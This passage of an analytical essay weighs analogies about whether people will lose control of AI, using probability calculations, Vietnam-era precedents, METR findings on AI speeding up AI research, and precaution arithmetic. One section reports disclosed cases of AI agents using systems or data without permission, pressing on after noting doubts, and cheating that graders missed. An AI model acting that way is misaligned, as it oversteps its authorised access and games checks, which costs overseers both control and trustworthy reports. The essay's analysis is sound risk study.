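A calculation can show which premise matters most. It starts from even odds that people will lose control of AI by the end of 2050. Its premises are that nobody chose the analogies for their conclusions and that all seven are relevant. As before, each analogy supports a conclusion 80 percent of the time if that conclusion is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false, unless a shared flaw makes its whole cluster agree either way.

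Give the reassuring cluster a 30 percent chance of such a flaw and the alarming cluster a 50 percent chance. The four reassuring analogies then have a likelihood ratio of 1.85, and the three alarming ones have a ratio of 1.42 in the opposite direction:

odds that people keep control = 1 × 1.85 ÷ 1.42 = about 1.3

That is a probability of about 56 percent. The table shows what happens with other assumptions.

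| Chance of a shared flaw | Four reassuring analogies | Three alarming analogies | Probability that people keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in either cluster | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Reassuring 30%, alarming 50% | 1.85 | 1.42 | 56% |
| Reassuring 50%, alarming 30% | 1.37 | 1.91 | 42% |
| 30% in both | 1.85 | 1.91 | 49% |
| 50% in both | 1.37 | 1.42 | 49% |

The 67 percent in the first row comes from naive counting, and it favours reassurance only because that side has one more analogy. When both clusters are equally likely to have a flaw, the extra analogy does not strengthen the case for reassurance, and at these levels it slightly weakens it. Swapping the 30 and the 50 moves the answer by 14 points, from mild reassurance to mild alarm. The answer therefore depends on which cluster's shared assumption is more likely to be false: that AI will remain a tool, or that it will have aims of its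 own.

The conflict is a reason to suspect a flaw. With a 30 percent chance of a flaw in one cluster and a 50 percent chance in the other, the chance that both are sound starts at 35 percent. But two sound clusters would very rarely be unanimous in opposite directions, so once we know that these two are, the chance that both are sound drops to about 2.5 percent. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros reach much the same conclusion about laboratories that keep contradicting each other.

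The model is weak here because it treats the two flaws as unrelated. AI can't be a mere tool and also have its own aims, so at least one of the two assumptions must be false. The 30 and 50 percent must therefore be the chances that each assumption is false and also determined every comparison in its cluster. The chances that each is merely false would add up to at least 100 percent.

We could suppose instead that exactly one cluster has the flaw. If there is a 30 percent chance that it is the reassuring one, the probability that people keep control is 64 percent. If that chance is 70 percent, the probability falls to 31 percent. The answer then depends even more on the shared assumptions.

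Relevance matters less than one might expect. If we keep only the comparisons that are mainly about control, the normal-technology thesis remains on the reassuring side, and the young predators and the more capable species remain on the alarming side. The result is then 51 percent with the original chances of a flaw and 41 percent with the chances swapped.

None of these numbers should change many minds. A ratio of 1.3 raises 90 percent confidence that people will keep control to 92 percent, and 10 percent confidence to 13 percent. If advocates chose the analogies, even these small increases mostly disappear. The calculation is more useful for showing what to argue about. Two people who get 56 and 42 percent from the same seven analogies can stop discussing the coffee and chimpanzee analogies and ask each other why they think AI will or won't develop lasting aims.

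### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Governments have faced conflicting analogies when making decisions. In July 1965 US President Lyndon Johnson was considering whether to add another 100,000 troops to the roughly 75,000 already committed to Vietnam. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, supported the increase, but George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed it. According to *This Day In History*, Ball sent Johnson a memo on 1 July saying that nobody could guarantee victory, however many troops the United States sent.

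Officials had three precedents in mind. In Korea, American troops had gone to war in 1950 to defend a non-communist South against a communist North, and the South had survived. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had given in to Hitler and got a larger war. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had beaten the French. Korea and Munich seemed to favour sending troops, and Dien Bien Phu was a warning against it.

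The precedents came up repeatedly at a meeting on 21 July, recorded in the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*. Ball asked whether the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, might avoid large battles as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler answered that constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. McNamara admitted that nobody knew what they would do when facing 175,000 Americans. The diplomat Henry Cabot Lodge thought the risk of a world war was greater if America stayed out, and saw a similarity to "our indolence at Munich".

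Both sides of the debate over Vietnam drew on the Korean War. Ball showed President Johnson a chart of how public support had changed as casualties rose in Korea, and warned that a long war in Vietnam would bring pressure to escalate. When Johnson asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving Korea, another adviser said the cases were "not analogous", because Korea had a settled status quo. The next day Johnson authorised a total of 44 battalions, according to *This Day In History*.

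*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) draws on interviews and declassified documents to argue that leaders used analogies to process information and reach decisions, as well as to justify decisions they had already made. It concludes that these three analogies can account for the choices America made, and it uses research in psychology to explain why policymakers often use analogies badly.

Nobody in the notes compares the three precedents or asks how much each should count. Munich was about the danger of giving way, while the French war was about whether a foreign army could win, so someone could accept both lessons and conclude that every option was bad. Ball's position was close to this. He called the choice "distasteful on either hand" and thought withdrawal would be less damaging.

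Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials how to use history, proposed a simple remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before relying on a precedent, write down its likenesses to the present case and its differences from it. A short version for 1965 might look like this:

| Precedent | Likeness to Vietnam | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | A communist North threatened a South that America supported | Korea had a settled status quo |
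| Munich | Giving way might encourage further aggression | Ball described the enemy as indigenous to the country |
| The French war | The enemy could avoid large battles | France was trying to restore colonial rule |

Someone in the government had already started on the remedy. *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, a memorandum of 30 June 1965 that Digital History has published, examines whether the French precedent was useful and treats the attempt to restore colonial rule as the central fact about France's involvement.

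France was a colonial power in Vietnam and the United States was not, but listing that difference doesn't show whether it weakens the analogy. The Americans might hope to do better if the French lost because the Vietnamese were fighting a colonial power, but they had little reason to if the French lost because guerrillas can refuse to fight on a stronger army's terms. Both causes probably contributed. So with each list, as with any other analogy, we also need to ask why the source case turned out as it did.

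The Vietnam case is better evidence about how people use conflicting analogies than about whether to trust the alarming ones. The French precedent looks like the right choice because the North won in 1975, but people could have said the same about the Korean precedent if the war in Vietnam had gone well.

Listing differences would also help in the AI debate, mainly because it treats both sides the same way. Sceptics can recite how AI differs from a tiger cub, and their opponents can recite how it differs from a calculator. Each side would have to write an equally thorough list for the comparisons it likes.

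### Keeping the rival analogies together

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, tries to avoid choosing between analogies. He compares AI to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work and the economy, and to personal computers, the internet and smartphones for the way it spreads. He says these comparisons only seem to contradict each other. He uses the nuclear one to argue for strict safety rules, the industrial one to argue for training and competition policy, and the computing one to predict that a few large companies will dominate.

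This works well as long as the comparisons answer different questions. A government can retrain workers and inspect dangerous AI systems at the same time. Makrehchi also notes how AI differs from each thing it is compared to. For example, he says AI spreads far more easily than nuclear technology, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, and concludes that treaties like those for arms control may be too slow.

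The approach doesn't help when two comparisons disagree about the same thing. Makrehchi expects AI to be governable in its typical effects but possibly catastrophic in extreme cases, and he gives no weights or probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent could both accept that description, but they would want very different policies, especially if safety rules slowed the economic benefits.

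Makrehchi's balanced account also rests on a reassuring argument. He says that history contains no true singularities, because people eventually brought every past disruption under new institutions. His list of seven events is a reference class, so it raises the usual questions about who chose it. It includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which he describes as absorbed by states and markets. For the many peoples already living in the Americas who lost most of their population and then control of their land, the Columbian Exchange belongs in the alarming cluster.

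Makrehchi is more helpful when he proposes five tests of whether AI is still following the familiar pattern. One is whether AI systems start to substantially improve their own training without human oversight. The result of that test could give people a reason to trust one comparison over another, whereas agreeing that all three are partly true does not.

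## Finding evidence that separates the two clusters, and acting before it arrives

Each analogy depends on a cause, and people can check whether that cause is at work in AI. Without that check, they could argue over the factory and tiger analogies indefinitely, because the history behind them won't change.

### From an analogy to a prediction

To turn an analogy into a prediction that can test it, someone has to name the cause it relies on, then describe what people would see if that cause operates in AI and what they would see if it doesn't. If the two descriptions are much the same, the prediction is useless.

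Factory owners gained the most from electric motors after they rearranged their factories, but they had bought motors to turn their old shafts long before that. The analogy with electricity therefore does not imply that few people will use AI for years. We would expect many users whether or not people have to reorganise first. A better prediction is that firms that redesign their work around AI will gain far more than firms that only buy it.

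The table does the same for three causes. The last is one that electricity lacked.

| Cause | If it operates in AI | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Users must reorganise before they gain much | Firms that redesign their work gain far more than firms that only buy AI | Firms gain soon after buying, however they work |
| People direct the tool | AI agents stop at the limits people set | Agents work around those limits to get a result |
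| AI speeds up its own development | Progress quickens without a matching rise in staff or computing power | Progress keeps pace with staff and computing power |

People should write such predictions down early, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve some credit for trying to make predictions in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, though they don't give probabilities.

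### Adoption

Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technologies, told a conference of historians in November 2026 that the adoption of generative AI had so far been totally normal, even boring. Vinsel's newsletter, How to Think About Technology (2026), published the talk as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. Drawing on sociologists such as Everett Rogers, Vinsel describes adoption as hearing about a tool and then learning to use it. A few enthusiasts go first, others watch them, and most people wait until the tool is plainly useful and easy to learn. Hype gets people to experiment, but they soon drop tools that don't work for them.

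This sequence fits electricity well, but it is weaker evidence about speed, since enthusiasts, imitators and latecomers could follow one another over four years or forty. Vinsel also mentions that managers can force a tool on their staff, so a firm could adopt AI much faster than its workers would have chosen to.

Revenue suggests a faster pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. That total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has been growing at an 8-fold annual rate in 2026.

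Some of that acceleration comes from the mix of companies. Todd says that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

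A defender of the normal-technology thesis can say that revenue measures only purchases, and that a firm can buy AI the way factory owners bought electric motors to drive their old shafts. Someone who expects rapid change can answer that people don't keep paying for a tool they don't use. Todd adds that competition from open-source models keeps prices down, so customers probably get more value than they pay for.

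Choosing between these readings is hard without knowing what customers do with AI after they buy it. Several more years of such growth would count against a forty-year wait for benefits, because customers who gained nothing would eventually stop paying. But the better test is still to compare firms that redesigned their work with firms that didn't, much as Damron compared electrified mills with others. Even a clear result would mostly show how quickly AI brings benefits, and would reveal little about whether people can control it.

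### AI speeding its own development

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides more direct evidence about the third cause. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

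Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. The main one comes from an index that combines many benchmarks:

- On Anthropic's version of the index, scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gives 1.4.

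METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but researchers saw "signs of life". Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

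Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Progress comes from better methods as well as more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra estimates that they are improving two to three times as fast.

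Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement in methods depends on the square root of each:

rate of improvement = constant × √labour × √compute for experiments

With the same compute, it takes four to nine times as much labour to make methods improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times as much, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If better AI keeps increasing the speed-up, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, although Cotra's figures depend heavily on the model.

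Measures of output are easy to misread in either direction. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree.

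The normal-technology reading starts from what METR measured. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how well it applies to messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes this point more strongly, using data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 110 for both.

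Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of useful work. It doesn't show that the acceleration isn't real, because AI could be much worse at real tasks than the charts suggest and still speed up the people who do them.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. Davidson separates this from the conclusion that research would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, for which the evidence is weaker. Progress has roughly doubled without a shortage of compute for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But compute could still become the limit later, and some new methods may work only in models trained at a larger scale.

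Narayanan and Kapoor have another possible reply, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the laboratory. But they concede, in a passage quoted in the joint Asterisk article, that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely "if RSI is achieved", meaning recursive self-improvement. METR found the beginning of the process that worries the other side, though it did not find AI improving itself without people. Given the concession, METR's result should count at least slightly against the thesis.

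How far it should change anyone's view about control is another matter. Suppose you start with even odds that AI substantially speeds up its own development, and METR's finding raises that to 80 percent. Suppose you also think the chance of losing control by 2050 is 70 percent if AI has this effect and 30 percent if it doesn't. Your overall estimate then rises from 50 percent to:

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 percent

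A finding that multiplies the odds of the cause by four changes the final estimate by only twelve percentage points. The change would be even smaller for someone who thinks control depends mainly on what people allow AI to do.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. The agents generally used systems or data without permission, and some went ahead after recording doubts about whether they should. Most cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI often learned of them months later.

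The nineteen cases show that agents sometimes behave as the alarming cluster leads us to expect, but not how often, because the cases are not a sample of what agents usually do. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits the company to disclosing instances of misalignment, so it selects for that behaviour. An analyst told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), that the process is a step in the right direction but remains "internal and voluntary".

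This evidence still weakens the assumption that AI systems, like calculators, have no aims. When something blocked them, some of these agents looked for another way to get a result, which a calculator never does. They had aims in the limited sense of working towards a result and getting round obstacles. In several cases, though, people had asked for the result, and the agent went too far in pursuing it. This is weaker than evidence of an aim that lasts from one task to the next.

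Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, say the AI safety community has seen such incidents largely as a crisis for alignment. They present their view as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. Asking why the agents had so much access fits their thesis. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, go further and object to the word "rogue" because it draws investigators' attention to the model and away from the managers who decided how to build and test it.

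OpenAI's response included measures that suit each side. It cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. These are controls outside the model, of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It also improved the way it grades models for alignment, which would matter little if access were the only problem. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that automated graders had been rewarding cheating they failed to notice, which made agents more likely to cheat again. If so, the graders were like the deer that can't see a tiger's orange coat, and training didn't remove the cheating they missed.

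Researchers could learn more by changing an agent's task and checking whether it returns to the old goal. If its aims come only from its instructions, it should drop the old goal nearly every time. If it often returns to that goal, that would be much better evidence for the alarming cluster than another published case of an agent trying too hard.

### Findings that neither cluster led people to expect

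Neither cluster would have led anyone to expect an agent that questions whether it has permission, finds an excuse and carries on with its assignment, since calculators can't be overzealous about an assignment and tigers don't look for excuses. A very determined contractor might be a closer comparison, but it is another analogy chosen after seeing the behavior.

Neither cluster is any better as a guide to a case where progress accelerates rapidly inside a laboratory while adoption outside it stays fairly ordinary. The history of electricity includes ordinary adoption but not rapid acceleration inside a laboratory. We can't infer anything about either from the comparison with a more capable species, because it leaves out how the new species came to exist.

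People who follow AI closely were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz, who wasn't surprised, puts the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

Social effects may be harder to foresee than technical ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of 2026 as eerily accurate about the technology but wrong about its effects on society, which Kokotajlo conceded. They add that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections did not materialise. This should make both clusters cautious, because each tries to predict what will happen to people from what a technology can do.

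### What the rival forecasters agreed to watch

The *AI 2027* and normal-technology teams' joint article in Asterisk grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where several participants spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. In the article, the teams settle on a test further in the future, which depends on "strong AGI", their term for AI systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

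Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade after 2025. A slow route to strong AGI would not refute the view in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor think training larger models in a laboratory won't be enough to build strong AGI because it would also need feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think strong AGI within the decade is more likely than not.

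The test clearly identifies one direction of failure, but by the time strong AGI is in use, it may be too late to take some of the precautions people were arguing about.

The two teams also made shared forecasts, some of which are already out of date. They expected that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that could not work alone for long, and that in early 2029 it would still be unable to discover new science independently. By late 2026, agents were working alone for long stretches and proving major new results in mathematics.

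Another shared forecast is now in question. The teams expected that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, "but not dramatically so", because some other part would hold it back. METR estimates a doubling, with people still doing the most important parts. Cotra notes that Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at a doubling of progress.

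When a forecast that both sides made turns out wrong, it is evidence for one side only if that side had less reason to be surprised. The *AI 2027* team had agreed "only barely" that the world would look much the same in early 2029, and its members' median dates for strong AGI ran from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. Faster progress was less surprising on the *AI 2027* view, so it should shift some confidence towards that view.

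They all said that researchers should develop measures that would distinguish the two futures in advance, and that they were working on some together. Such measures would be more valuable than most further argument about the electricity analogy, because both sides would have agreed on them before seeing the results.

### How earlier forecasters did

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives early evidence of how well two kinds of forecaster have done. In 2022 it asked 169 people to estimate risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Superforecasters tend to start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened.

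By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI then achieved:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
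| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four questions all depend on language models improving faster than expected, so the specialists' better results on them are not independent evidence. Multiplying their advantage across the four would favour them by about 65 to 1, but it would repeat the mistake of counting two readers of the same newspaper as two witnesses. Their advantage on a typical question, about 2.5 to 1, is a safer guide.

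Specialists may also expect more from any technology they know well. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Such optimism would explain why the specialists' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

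Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk, so we can't settle the dispute by adopting the views of the most accurate forecasters. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9 percent chance, and superforecasters gave it 1 percent.

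### When precaution pays

Governments and companies have to decide what to do long before 2050, and probably before any test of this kind settles the matter. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution that turns out to be needless, and *L* the loss from failing to take one that was needed. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, taking the precaution has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and going without it has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Precaution is therefore the cheaper choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or:

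*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *C* ÷ *L*

The left-hand side is the odds of danger. The formula assumes that the precaution works and that *L* already accounts for the precaution's downsides when it is needed.

The calculation with both clusters put the chance that people will keep control at 56 or 42 percent, depending on which cluster was more likely to have a shared flaw. The table applies the rule to both figures.

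| Chance of keeping control | Odds of losing it | If *L* = 9*C* (threshold 0.11) | If *L* = *C* (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 44 to 56, or 0.79 | Take the precaution | Don't take it |
| 42% | 58 to 42, or 1.38 | Take the precaution | Take the precaution |

Two people who get these results can disagree about whether AI will develop lasting aims and still agree on a precaution that costs a ninth of what it might save. They disagree about whether to take a precaution only if *L* is between about 0.7 and 1.3 times *C*.

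The agreement depends on starting from even odds. Someone who was already 90 percent confident that people would keep control would put the danger at about 8 percent using the first calculation and 13 percent using the second. At *L* = 9*C* the precaution is justified only when the danger is above 10 percent, so now only the second calculation supports it. People with different starting points will therefore disagree about different precautions. It helps to name the precaution before arguing about the probability, because publishing the results of safety tests costs far less than halting development for ten years.

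The *p* in the formula should also be the chance of disaster without the precaution. The claim about 2050 concerns what will actually happen, after whatever precautions people take, so its probability may understate the case for taking them. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, explains the problem with asteroids. If people would certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of one destroying humanity is about zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme.

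Sharpe doubts that anyone can define a world without precautions for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. This is a serious objection to using one number for AI risk in general, but it is less of a problem for a specific precaution. For example, we can compare a world where outside auditors inspect every leading model with one where they don't.

### Precautions that add to the danger

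Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that the precaution may not work as intended. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that drastic measures motivated by fear of an uncontrollable superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case, they expect harms like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A rule that allowed only a few companies to build advanced AI, for example, might give those companies even more power.

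We can add this to the formula. If a precaution prevents only a share *e* of the loss, it pays when:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*)

At *L* = 9*C*, a precaution that prevents half the loss has a threshold of 0.22, and both calculations still support it. For one that prevents a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 1.11, and the two calculations give different answers again. If the precaution does nothing or adds to the danger, *e* is zero or negative, and no probability of disaster can justify it. Supporters of a precaution therefore have to show that it would help, as well as that the possible loss is large.

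Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasts of AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy, but also that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, another AI Snake Oil reader, reasonably asks how they can be confident of the second claim if the first is true. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thinks policies should also help if it is high. He concludes only that uncertainty alone doesn't favour leaving AI unrestricted, not that governments should restrict it.

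Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, for catastrophic risks as well as more diffuse ones. This means preparing institutions to adapt quickly to unpredictable harms rather than trying to prevent them all. Their case is strongest where people can recover from a mistake. For example, officials who failed to foresee a new kind of cyberattack can still repair the damaged systems, and defenders can use AI to find the next weakness before attackers do.

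Resilience is a less convincing answer to the claim about 2050, because people who can no longer correct the systems or shut them down cannot adapt. Resilience also works less well when AI advances faster. If the pace of AI progress doubles, a regulator that needs two years to respond to a problem will face systems that have advanced as far as they used to in four.

The best answer to this is that resilience can include measures taken beforehand. In their joint Asterisk article, both teams say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also support independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and want governments to watch for rapid AI progress in secret. They disagree about how long such limits would hold. Kokotajlo's team expects controls outside the model to fail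 as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment essential.

Measures that both teams support are the obvious place to begin, because they don't require settling the dispute first. The think tank CFG looked for such options more systematically by testing policies for Europe against five scenarios, including one in which a few big companies dominate the market, one with an arms race between the United States and China, and one with international cooperation. It found twenty policies that perform well in all five. A policy chosen this way may still be too weak for the worst case, because one drastic enough for that case would probably do badly in the others.

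More burdensome measures could wait for a trigger, such as a measured rate of progress, that people agree on in advance. Anthropic's safety policy already contains such thresholds, but it can be hard to tell when a company has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. A trigger will be more useful if somebody outside the company can see the evidence and judge when it has been met.
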